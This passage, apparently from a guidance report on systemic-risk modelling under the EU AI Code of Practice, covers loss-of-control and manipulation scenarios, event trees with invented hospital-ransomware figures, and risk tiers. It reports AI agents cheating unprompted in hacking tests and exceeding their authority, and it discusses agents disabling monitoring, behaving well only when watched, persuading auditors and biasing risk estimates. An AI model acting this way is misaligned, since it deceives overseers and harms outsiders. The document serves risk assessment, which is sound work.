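The invented case takes place before any customer has used the model, which is when loss-of-control scenarios most need to start. A company's own agents may work on its source code, its security systems and the training of its next model, access that no customer gets. The safeguards planned for release may not be ready. No outside users are there to notice that something is wrong, and the staff who could may be relying on the same agents to check the work.

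A signatory's staff may use a model every day for months before the Code's full assessment. An assessment before release usually comes in time for CBRN and cyber misuse, because most of the danger comes when outsiders gain access, but it may come too late for loss of control. A signatory can correct for this by setting one of its own trigger points at the first internal use with broad access.

#### Can anyone produce evidence for these scenarios?

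Capability is the easiest of the three ingredients to test. The Zero Energy results are also relevant to loss of control, because a model that can take over a network when told to has the skill to do it without being told.

There is also some evidence on models' propensity to break rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI measured how often models broke the rules unprompted in hacking tests. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. These are lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed cases. More capable models didn't clearly cheat more often, so developers have to measure this propensity in each model rather than infer it from benchmark scores.

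Even if agents rarely take harmful shortcuts, the harm can add up when they have many opportunities. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, one task in 100 offers a harmful shortcut, and the agents take 8 percent of those shortcuts. They would commit eight harmful acts a day, and if monitoring stopped 95 percent of them, about 12 a month would still get through. The 8 percent comes from hacking tests, where the agent's task is to break in, and the rate in ordinary office work could be far lower. A developer can get a better figure from its own logs.

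None of this settles the dispute over the severe scenarios. The Hugging Face attack showed that loss of control has a mechanism, contrary to one objection, but only for a limited failure in which agents exceed their authority and harm outsiders. A sceptic can accept that and still doubt that people could permanently lose the ability to shut a model down, since operators can still switch off an agent that breaks a rule by cheating in a test.

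Testing each ingredient of a scenario separately could miss how a model behaves when they are combined. The model might follow the rules whenever it has little chance of getting away with breaking them, and stop once it has the capability and the opportunity. The separate tests would then look reassuring, and multiplying their results would give far too low an estimate of the risk. The usual defence of this approach is that nobody can safely observe the final step. Engineers likewise test a nuclear reactor's pumps and valves, then work out what happens if several fail together, but this works because a pump doesn't behave differently when the backup generator is down.

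That argument is sound, but it can make a scenario impossible to refute. If a developer counts bad behaviour as evidence of danger and good behaviour as evidence that the model recognised the test, no result could lower its estimate of the risk. The card's entry on what would show the scenario to be wrong prevents this if the developer fills it in before testing. For example, six months of internal logs with no attempt to disable monitoring, on systems where the agents could have done so, ought to lower the estimate somewhat.

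The evidence is good enough to support scenarios in which agents go beyond their instructions and do limited damage. For permanent loss of control, there is evidence for the early steps, but the last ones rest on argument. A developer can label each step on the card as based on evidence or on argument.

### Harmful manipulation: populations and long exposure

A manipulation scenario has to describe a population, how and how often its members come into contact with the model, and what changes as a result, because a single conversation that changes one person's mind isn't a systemic risk. It also has to include somebody's strategy, because the Code's entry covers only strategic distortion.

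The Signatory Taskforce discussed manipulation in March 2026. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has suggested sorting manipulation scenarios by whether people are exposed to the model through a chatbot, a third-party application, an agent or disseminated content. This is practical because the route largely determines what a developer can see and do.

| Route | How people meet the model | What the developer can observe |
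|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | They talk to it in the developer's own product | Whole conversations, and how often people return |
| Third-party application | They use another company's app, which gives the model its role | The app's requests, but often little about the people using it |
| Agent | It contacts them or negotiates with them on someone's behalf | The agent's messages, but rarely what people do afterwards |
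| Disseminated content | They see posts or videos that someone made with the model | The request that produced the content, but not who saw it |

The routes also need different evidence. An experiment in which people chat with a model is directly relevant to chatbots and partly relevant to apps. It provides little evidence about disseminated content, where people can't ask questions and may scroll past.

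#### The persuasion experiments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence, from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

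The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for an average of about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 8.2 more than ordinary people. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

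When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the message length and typing speed of the debaters, its advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version. Across the groups, persuasive effect rose with the number of claims, and accurate claims persuaded people no better than inaccurate ones.

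In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence relative to the control group, and a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. By then, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

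#### Does a persuasion experiment show a societal risk?

A scenario for harmful manipulation needs more than experimental evidence that a model can persuade people. The experiments measure the effect of one conversation on people who were paid to take part, and who talked for a median of 14 minutes when the topic was policy. A scenario also has to explain why millions of people would spend that long discussing politics with a model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure generally varies much more than persuasiveness does, so a less persuasive message that reaches everyone may matter more than a very persuasive one that few people read.

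The effect on overall opinion depends on who else is persuading. If two parties use equally good models on the same voters, their efforts may largely cancel out, but not if only one has access or if the developer decides which positions its model will argue for. The effect may also be smaller than it looks if an AI conversation replaces a leaflet or a canvasser's visit that would have moved the same person in the same direction. Persuasion isn't necessarily manipulation, since someone who changes their mind because a model gave them accurate information is better off. Worryingly, though, people in the study could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, so a campaign built on false claims would probably have worked about as well.

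The largest unknown is the effect of repeated conversations. Suppose a person has one such conversation every month, and the effect fades at the steady rate implied by a fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months. If each conversation only restores the original effect, opinion never moves by more than about 13 points. If each adds its full effect to what remains of the earlier ones, the total approaches 74 points, which is hard to believe on a 100-point scale. The true figure is probably much closer to 13, but no experiment here measured it, and a scenario about long exposure depends on it.

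Some evidence suggests that chatbots' replies become riskier over long conversations. ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) scored the replies of companion and general-purpose chatbots from 1 to 5 for risk in conversations about extremism. The average rose from 1.6 at the start to 2.1 at the end. The increase is modest, and the scores don't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. Still, it suggests that single-question tests will underestimate the risk to people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

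The experiments are good evidence that a model can change opinions more than a skilled person can, which is one step of a manipulation scenario. They justify writing the scenario and testing for that ability. To estimate the societal effect, a developer also needs data on how many people discuss such subjects with its model and how often they return, which it can partly get from its own usage logs. For disseminated content, the developer lacks even this data. Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's trade board, argues that existing legal categories largely fail to cover societal risks from users' exposure to AI products, because they tend to require an identifiable victim. A developer that waits for complaints from individuals will miss the same risks.

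### Scenarios that cross categories

Some of the most plausible scenarios belong under two or three of the specified risks. The Hugging Face attack was a cyberattack by agents that nobody had told to attack. AISI later reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents in a cyber testing exercise that ran seven models 122 times on two ranges. In the hospital scenario, the criminals need persuasive writing to deceive staff before they need any technical skill. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with aims of its own could use persuasion on its human auditors, which would combine manipulation with loss of control. An intruder might also use a model's hacking ability to steal confidential research from a laboratory, so that a cyber scenario supplies the missing step in a CBRN one.

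Developers can miss cases that combine two risks when different teams test for each. If one group tests hacking skill and another tests whether agents follow instructions, each may conclude that its own result is tolerable, and nobody asks what a skilled agent that ignores instructions would do. To check for such cases, a team can write two sentences for each of the six pairs of specified risks, one on how the first risk could lead to the second and one on the reverse. Most of the 12 sentences will be far-fetched, and the team can discard them. The rest should become scenarios, with people from both groups working on them.

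A scenario that crosses categories should appear under every risk it involves, so that each team sees it, but the developer should count its harm only once. Otherwise, a hospital attack involving both cyber offence and manipulation would raise the totals for both. Choosing safeguards takes more care, because they depend on the source of the harm. Refusals and account bans can stop a criminal who misuses a model, but not a company's own agent that starts attacking other networks during a routine job. Someone has to monitor the agent and be able to cut off its access.

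## From a scenario to an estimate of risk

The hospital scenario traces a path from five criminals to postponed operations, but it contains no probabilities. Under Measure 3.3 of the Code, a signatory models the risk by specifying the pathways that lead to harm, and under Measure 3.4 it estimates how probable and how severe the harm is.

### What the two measures require

Risk modelling must take account of the scenarios and what the signatory has learned while identifying and analysing the risk. The estimate must also take account of serious incidents. These steps may overlap and repeat. For example, a team might make a rough estimate, find that it depends mainly on one doubtful step in the scenario, and design a test for that step. The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) likewise expects findings from risk modelling to inform the design of evaluations.

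The signatory can express its estimate in numbers or in words. Samwald and colleagues give three examples: a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix that combines two verbal ratings (such as "unlikely" and "high impact"), and a matrix that combines a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. A probability distribution is also acceptable. The signatory includes the estimate in the Model Report, along with the results of the risk modelling.

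Both measures require methods that are at least "state of the art". The glossary defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, but the Code names no particular methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what the state of the art is. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (The Future Society, 2026) argues that the term is best seen as a process that the wider expert community advances.

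A developer may report a risk in words, such as "moderate", but this freedom covers only the format of the estimate. A developer that picked the word in a meeting without working through any pathway would not have followed Measure 3.3.

### The hospital scenario as an event tree

Event trees and fault trees came into large-scale use with the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. To get an estimate from an event tree, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each branch.

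Here the initiating event is an attempt by a low-skilled group to attack one hospital. The figures are all invented and cover ordinary attacks on single hospitals, whereas the scenario card describes a severe attack on six neighbouring hospitals.

| Step | Probability without the model | Attempts that pass it (of 200) | Probability with the model | Attempts that pass it (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
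| Find a hospital with a weak point | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 150 |
| Deceive staff into giving access | 0.2 | 20 | 0.4 | 60 |
| Extend access within the network | 0.3 | 6 | 0.45 | 27 |
| Lock records and booking systems | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| Keep them locked because backups fail | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 5.4 |

Without the model, the probability that an attempt succeeds is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.006, so 200 attempts a year lead to 1.2 successful attacks on average. The model makes it easier to deceive staff and to move through the network, which raises the probability to 0.018. It also lets the criminals make 300 attempts a year, so they succeed 5.4 times on average. If each success costs €2 million, the expected yearly harm rises from €2.4 million to €10.8 million.

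The increase is a factor of 4.5, the product of 1.5 (more attempts), 2 (better deception) and 1.5 (better movement through the network). Deception contributes most, so the developer should check that estimate first. But a safeguard can work at any step. Because the probabilities multiply, halving any one of them halves the expected harm, so the best step to target may be the one where a safeguard costs least.

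The same calculation can be used to compare the fully elicited model with the model under safeguards, as the Model Report requires. The figure of €10.8 million assumes that every group can use the model without restriction. If safeguards deny the model's help to three-quarters of the groups, and those groups carry on as they would have without it, the expected harm falls to €4.5 million.

#### Average harm and bad years

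The choice of measure can change how large an increase in risk appears. If attacks happen independently and each costs exactly €2 million, the model raises the probability that a year's damage exceeds €10 million from about 0.15 percent to about 45 percent. This is a 300-fold increase, although the average harm rises only 4.5 times. A developer that reports only the average would hide how much more likely damage above €10 million has become.

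The average of €2 million also omits the six-hospital attack on the card, which costs €60 million. If such an attack has a 1 in 20 chance of happening in a given year, it adds €3 million to the expected yearly harm, more than all the single-hospital attacks add without the model. If the model raises that chance to 1 in 4, the attack adds €15 million instead. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their cyber models, because experts find it hard to allow for rare extreme losses when estimating an average. They suggest modelling such losses separately. Neither figure includes deaths, so a developer would need to report them alongside the cost.

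### Fault trees

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from a failure back to its causes. Here the failure is that the hospital can't restore its records. The attackers might lock the backups too (probability 0.25), or the backups might be faulty (probability 0.2). Either cause is enough, so the analyst joins them with an "OR" gate. If the causes are independent, the probability that at least one occurs is 0.25 + 0.2 − (0.25 × 0.2) = 0.4, the figure in the table.

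An "AND" gate applies when every cause has to occur for an event to happen. If the hospital kept a second, independent set of backups that was just as likely to fail, the attackers would succeed only if both sets failed, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The expected harm with the model would fall from €10.8 million to about €4.3 million. But if the same contractor managed both sets with the same password, they would tend to fail together, and the second would add little protection.

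### Bayesian networks and dependent steps

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. For three steps A, B and C, the formula is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). Experts can easily forget this condition and estimate each step by itself.

Suppose half of the hospitals have good defences. Attackers there have a 0.1 chance of extending their access and a 0.2 chance of locking the systems. At the other half, the chances are 0.5 and 0.8. The averages are 0.3 and 0.5, as in the table, and their product is 0.15. But attackers who manage to extend their access are mostly in badly defended hospitals, where locking the systems is also easy. Once attackers have extended their access, their chance of locking the systems is therefore 0.7 rather than 0.5. The true probability of passing both steps is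 0.21, which is 40 percent higher than 0.15.

A Bayesian network represents such connections in a diagram. Each node is an uncertain quantity, and the arrows show which quantities depend on which. Here, a node for the quality of a hospital's defences would have arrows to both steps. The AI model's abilities can also connect steps. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that is good at creating malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

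A team can also use the network to combine expert judgement with new evidence. Suppose experts put the chance of deceiving staff with the model's help at 0.4, and the team gives this judgement the same weight as four successes in ten trials. In an authorised exercise, testers using the model then deceive staff at 12 of 20 hospitals. Combining the two gives 16 successes in 30 trials, so the estimate rises to 0.53. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 5.4 to 7.2 a year, and the expected harm from €10.8 million to €14.4 million.

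Despite these advantages, a network can require many probabilities. A yes-or-no node that depends on five other yes-or-no nodes needs 32, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume independent parameters, which avoids the work of estimating these probabilities, but that this assumption is rarely justified.

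### Where the probabilities come from

For the case without AI, a team can use police figures, reports from security companies and past attacks. Even these data are poor. Attackers seldom publish their failures, and victims may hide attacks to protect their reputation, so nobody has good records of how often each step succeeds. The data will also get worse as criminals adopt AI, because recent attacks that show what they could do without it will be harder to find.

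No historical record shows how much a new model will help, so the team has to ask experts. Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first works alone and gives four figures for a step: the lowest plausible probability, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. The group then discusses the answers and the reasoning behind them. Each expert revises their figures privately, and the team combines the results. Asking for limits and confidence separately is meant to reduce overconfidence.

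#### From a test score to a probability

Experts have to translate a test score into a probability before it can be used in an event tree. A model that solves 60 percent of a set of hacking puzzles doesn't necessarily have a 60 percent chance of getting through a hospital's network.

Murray and colleagues rank the tasks in a benchmark by difficulty and select about five. For each one, they ask experts to imagine that it is the hardest task an AI model can solve more than nine times out of ten. The experts then estimate the chance that attackers with full access to that model would succeed at a given step. They consider both the skills the task requires and the other abilities such a model would probably have.

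In the hospital scenario, experts might estimate the chance of extending access at 0.3 for a model that can solve only the easiest of five tasks, rising to 0.35, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.7 with each harder task a model can solve. If tests show that the new model can reliably solve the third task but not the fourth, the team enters 0.45. The team also knows that a later model able to solve the fourth task would raise the estimate to 0.6, which helps it plan safeguards.

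The weakest part of this method is the match between the test and the step. In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues considered 24 benchmarks and kept two: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real security flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them. Neither measures social engineering, the skill of deceiving people into giving access, so experts had to infer it from technical ability. This gap would badly weaken the hospital estimate because deception accounts for the largest part of the increase. An exercise with real staff would provide better evidence than either benchmark.

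Models also don't always solve tasks in the expected order. A model might fail the third task and pass the fourth, and the team would then have to decide which probability applies.

#### Combining the ranges

Experts give ranges, so the final estimate should be a range too. Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each quantity from an expert's range, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of harm estimates. They draw all the values in one run from the same expert, because a person who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others.

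If experts share a pessimistic or optimistic bias, multiplying their probabilities compounds it. If all five baseline probabilities in the hospital example were 1.5 times as high, their product would be about 7.6 times as high (1.5⁵), and the expected harm without the model would be €18.2 million instead of €2.4 million. Experts could easily disagree by that much on a single probability (0.2 versus 0.3, for instance). If errors of this size were independent, they would partly cancel out, as in pooled forecasts, and the result would typically be off by a factor of about 2.5. A team should therefore find out whether its experts all relied on the same report or made the same assumption.

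### SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The most detailed application of these methods to AI is the cyber study by Murray and colleagues, published by the research organisation SaferAI. They estimated the yearly economic damage in each of their nine scenarios at three levels of AI: no useful AI, the best systems of October 2025, and a future system that can solve every task in the two benchmarks.

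Expected damage was higher with 2025 AI than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase. A system that could solve every benchmark task would raise the damage substantially further. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios. In some, AI mainly increased the number of attackers, while in others it mainly improved the chance of success or raised the damage from each attack.

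In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected damage fell. One explanation in the study is that the AI tools of 2025 might slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. The other is that the fall may be partly a statistical artefact, because the estimators in these scenarios gave narrower ranges than the baseline. For quantities such as damage, the study uses a distribution whose average is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. With values of 5, 10 and 100, the average is about 24. If an estimator lowers only the highest value, to 15, the average falls to 10.

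#### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. One scenario, ransomware against small companies, required up to 50 estimates from each expert, covering ten quantities at five levels of difficulty. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers therefore used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. At 50 estimates per scenario, a developer with 54 scenarios would need up to 2,700 from each expert.

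Eight of the nine published results depend on simulated experts, who could be compared with human experts only on the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities there were on average within 6 percent of the humans', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compound, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times as large.

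The human answers had flaws as well. One expert seems to have overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third of the figure without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

It is hard to tell whether the study's totals are too high or too low. The researchers assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defences don't improve, which raises the totals, but they also count only economic damage and some kinds of attack, which lowers them. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage, but think the results can help to set priorities. Even the priorities may need revision, since models released in 2026 have done far better in simulated attacks.

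### Other ways to put numbers on AI risk

Some researchers avoid estimating every step. Murray and colleagues describe a study by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) that used more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyberattacks to choose representative types of attack. Experts then identified bottlenecks, defined as steps that take at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources, and the researchers measured how much AI reduced the resources needed for those steps. This method suits attacks limited mainly by money and time, but it is less informative about attacks that depend on luck or a victim's mistake.

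For biological risks, Righetti and Halstead start from a hypothetical test result. They ask, for example, how much the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if AI enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. This lets a developer know before a trial what its result would imply. But somebody still has to estimate how many such people would want to cause an epidemic, which a laboratory trial can't help with.

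Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands instead of exact probabilities. They multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. They place each result in one of several bands that span orders of magnitude. A team that can't choose between 2 and 4 percent may still agree on "between 1 and 10 percent". The drawback is that a safeguard could halve the risk without moving it into a lower band.

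Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's method with their own earlier proposal, a Bayesian network designed to show whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold. The network contains less detail about individual attacks and more about how defences and other conditions interact. They conclude that the choice of model should depend on the question. A developer that wants to know which safeguard works best needs a detailed pathway, while a regulator checking a threshold needs a model that is clearest near that threshold.

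### The case for numbers

Words such as "significant" or "unlikely" hide disagreement. Two experts may both call an attack unlikely when one means a 30 percent chance and the other 1 percent. If they write down a probability for each step, they can see whether they disagree about the criminals' skill, the hospital's defences or the number of attempts. They can then look for evidence on that point.

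Numbers also make an estimate easier to check. As Murray and colleagues note, if a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and reported damage doesn't change, its designers know they have to explain the difference. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. The same researchers tested one of their expert reviewers by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This was only one person and three planted errors, but he would have had much more trouble spotting false ratings if they had been words like "moderate".

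Another advantage is that a developer can compare two models, or two safeguards, if it calculates harm in the same way for both. It can also notice when several abilities that seem tolerable separately become dangerous together. In the hospital example, three modest changes together multiply the expected harm by 4.5.

### The case against, and some replies

Much of the criticism comes from people who want quantitative modelling to succeed. Several SaferAI researchers contributed to Jackson and colleagues' paper, so its list of problems is well informed. Their involvement also makes its conclusion that the field needs more such work less surprising.

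**False precision.** A figure such as €10.8 million looks like a measurement even when it comes from seven guesses. More detail can make this worse, because each extra step needs another guess. Developers can address this by publishing a range and showing which assumptions affect it most. Comparisons are also more reliable than totals. In the hospital example, the model doesn't change how likely the criminals are to find a weak point, lock the systems or defeat the backups, so an error in any of those probabilities changes both totals but not the 4.5-fold increase. This is a good reason to use numbers to compare safeguards, but it doesn't help a developer that has to show that the total harm is below a fixed limit.

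**No base rates.** Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but nobody has records of AI-caused catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model can't be shown to be valid without comparing it with outcomes, yet its purpose is to prevent those outcomes. They suggest validating parts of the model, for instance by checking the experts' predictions for one step against the results of a trial with novices. Another check is whether the most important factors keep the same ranking when different experts supply the figures, but this tests only consistency, since every expert could share the same mistake. Cyber models can use much more data than the others. For loss of control, there isn't even a baseline without AI to compare with.

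**Missing scenarios.** An estimate covers only the scenarios the team modelled, so the total is often a lower bound. If hospitals account for a fifth of the harm from attacks of this type, the full figure is €54 million rather than €10.8 million. If they account for a tenth, it is €108 million. Participants in the workshop thought that lower bounds could still help to rank safeguards, but that setting thresholds or giving assurance of safety requires an upper bound. A developer can add an allowance for missing scenarios, but its size is another guess. The developer can also build several models with different assumptions. If the totals differ but the same safeguard reduces the total most in every model, the developer can act on that result.

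An estimate may be out of date within months because defenders improve, attackers change tactics, and new AI models appear. The workshop participants favoured updating it when the evidence changes, such as after a new kind of attack, as well as at fixed dates. The team therefore has to record the assumption and the evidence behind each number, so that it can tell which numbers a new incident affects.

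**Circular estimates.** Developers who substitute language models for scarce experts may be using a system to estimate the danger of systems much like itself. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models might give biased answers, perhaps strategically. As in the search for risks, this problem is greatest for loss of control, where people also have the least data to check the answers against. Simulated experts are easier to justify for a first pass through many cyber scenarios, if people then re-estimate the steps that matter most.

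A verbal estimate has the same problems, but the reader can't see where they are. Someone who calls the hospital risk "moderate" has also made assumptions about the criminals' chances, has no better records and may have left out the same scenarios. The strongest argument for using words is that people may trust a number more than they should, particularly people outside the team that knows its weaknesses.

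A developer can reduce that danger by matching the format of its estimate to the evidence. For cyber offence, it can usually justify a range of probabilities and damages. For CBRN risk, it can give figures for the steps that trials have tested and broad bands for attackers' intentions. For a permanent loss of control, it might estimate how often agents disable their monitoring and describe the later steps in words. Multiplying a measured rate by several guesses would produce a single figure, but readers could not tell which part of it was measured.

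## How scenarios shape tests, risk tiers and release decisions

A developer's scenario card affects how hard testers push the model, where the developer sets its risk tiers, which duties it can skip and what it tells the AI Office. The hospital scenario, whose figures are again invented, illustrates these effects.

### Tests that fit the attacker

Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation to be state of the art and at least match what the misuse actors in the scenario could achieve. To meet this standard, testers can give the model more computing time, better tools or different instructions, or train it further. The state-of-the-art requirement is the more demanding one when the attackers are weak. If the attacker is a hostile state, the developer may be unable to match its capabilities and should then widen the safety margin.

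The five criminals have little skill of their own, but they can copy a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) from a forum, download software that keeps the model working for hours, and spend €20,000. Testers should therefore not limit themselves to methods the criminals could invent. If the model succeeds in 2 percent of runs, a tester who tries three times has about a 6 percent chance of seeing a success, while criminals who can pay for 100 runs have about an 87 percent chance.

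Samwald and colleagues also require tests to match the way people are likely to use the model, including the tools that customers already connect to similar models. If customers have linked the previous model to email and telephone systems, a test of deception without those tools will understate the risk. Tests also need "external validity", which means that their results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. A developer can demonstrate this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. For the hospital scenario, the card translates into a test roughly like this:

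| On the card | In the test |
|---|---|
| Five fraudsters with €20,000 and three months | Novices with a similar budget, several weeks and any jailbreak they can find |
| Paid accounts with safeguards on | One round with the public version and one with the refusals removed |
| Hospital staff who give the group access | An authorised exercise at real hospitals |
| Work on 40 hospitals at once | Several mock networks in parallel |
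| Intrusion detection and backups | Defenders who respond to alerts, and backups that fail about as often as real ones |

The round of tests with safeguards on needs particular care. Under Appendix 3.3, the more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test it, including against people trying to defeat it. In the earlier estimate, safeguards cut the expected harm from €10.8 million to €4.5 million. A release decision based on that estimate would depend heavily on them, so a few hours of attempted jailbreaks would not be enough.

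Testers also have to decide how to score refusals. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 20 and refuses 30. Its score is 50 percent if refusals count as failures, 71 percent if they are left out and 80 percent if they count as successes. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that OpenAI counted them as successes when testing GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. She considers this defensible but objects that OpenAI's system card doesn't distinguish it from a technical choice, although it reflects a preference for one kind of error over another. A scenario helps testers choose. If it assumes that criminals have removed the model's refusals, counting refusals as successes is the cautious option. If it assumes that the safeguards are on, a refusal is a barrier, and the developer should measure how often it holds.

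Appendix 3.5 normally requires independent external evaluators to test the model too. If a developer searches early and finds none who are qualified, it can proceed without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July 2026 workshop with experts from 19 organisations, where the AI Office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence.

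The AI Office is also considering closer access. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access like its employees'. They could check whether the developer wrote its scenarios before the tests or adjusted them afterwards to fit the results.

### Deriving a tier from a bottleneck

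Measure 4.1 requires the developer to define risk tiers, describe how it will use them and justify why this keeps each risk acceptable. The Code doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, so the developer has to choose one. Suppose it decides that its model may add at most €2.5 million a year to the expected damage from attacks on single hospitals. (It would need separate limits for deaths and for the larger attack on six hospitals.)

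The expected damage was €2.4 million without the model and €10.8 million if every group could use it freely. The safeguards keep three-quarters of the groups from getting the model's help, so the model adds a quarter of the €8.4 million difference, or €2.1 million.

The developer then looks for a bottleneck, a step that holds back the whole attack and that a better model could ease. The criminals know fraud but have never broken into a network, so extending their access is one. Experts have already estimated their chance of doing so with models that can solve progressively harder hacking tasks. If everything else in the estimate stays the same, the added damage rises as follows:

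| Hardest task the model reliably solves | Chance of extending access | Damage added per year, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | €1.2 million |
| Second | 0.35 | €1.5 million |
| Third | 0.45 | €2.1 million |
| Fourth | 0.60 | €3.0 million |
| Fifth | 0.70 | €3.6 million |

The added damage passes €2.5 million between the third task and the fourth, so the tier should begin when a model can reliably solve the fourth. This tier meets the Code's requirements because it is defined by a capability, is measurable and lies above the current model's level, as that model solves only the third task. The developer can also justify the tier, because the added damage from models in it would exceed the limit under the present safeguards. The Framework must then describe, at a high level, the safeguards such models would need.

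Where the tier begins depends on the rest of the scenario. For example, the exercise at 20 hospitals raised the estimate for deceiving staff from 0.4 to 0.53. With the new figure, a model that solves the third task adds €3 million. The tier should therefore begin at the third task, and the current model has already reached it.

### Tiers without scenarios

A developer without a scenario might set its risk tier at solving half the tasks in a well-known hacking benchmark, but it would struggle to explain why it chose half rather than a third. It might also measure the wrong ability. A model that solved only the second hacking task, but was persuasive enough to raise the chance of deceiving staff from 0.4 to 0.8, would add €3.6 million a year while staying far below a tier based on hacking.

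Skill tests also do not measure changes in scale. If a new model were no more skilled than the current one but so cheap that criminals made 600 attempts a year instead of 300, the added damage would rise from €2.1 million to €4.8 million.

The tier based on the fourth task has the same weaknesses if used on its own, but the scenario shows which other quantities to watch. Measure 4.1 allows tiers to include risk estimates as well as capabilities. The developer could therefore place a model in the tier if it solves the fourth task or if its estimated damage exceeds the limit for any other reason.

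Tiers can also be too strict. A model may pass a virology exam while a novice who uses it fails in the laboratory. If the exam alone defined the tier, the developer might restrict useful research without preventing many attacks.

### Safety margins and overall risk

A model below the tier isn't automatically acceptable, because the estimate behind the tier may be wrong. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that accounts for possible changes in the sources of risk, errors in the assessment and failures of safeguards. The Code sets no percentage for this margin.

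The current model adds an estimated €2.1 million, which is within the limit. But if testers failed to bring out its full ability and it can solve the fourth task, it adds €3 million. If a new jailbreak spreads and the safeguards stop only half of the groups, it adds €4.2 million. If both happen, it adds €6 million. The developer doesn't have to assume that both will happen, but either alone would take the model over the limit, so a margin that allowed for even one of them would make the risk unacceptable.

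The overall systemic risk must be acceptable too. The Code gives no method for combining risks, and a developer can't simply add postponed operations to shifts in political opinion. The total can be large even when each risk is within its own limit. If a developer accepts a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe from each of the four specified risks, and they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost 4 percent. Several risks may also depend on the same safeguard, so one failure could raise them together. For example, a jailbreak that works for ransomware might also work for biological weapons.

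### When the risk is not acceptable

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If it hasn't, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must act before proceeding. It can withhold, restrict or withdraw the model and add safeguards, and it must then repeat the assessment.

In the hospital case, the developer might offer the model's strongest hacking abilities only to security professionals whose identity it has checked. Suppose this denies the model's help to at least 80 percent of criminal groups, even after a jailbreak has spread. If the model solves the fourth task, it then adds €2.4 million, just within the limit. But the change also creates a new scenario, in which the criminals steal or buy a professional's account.

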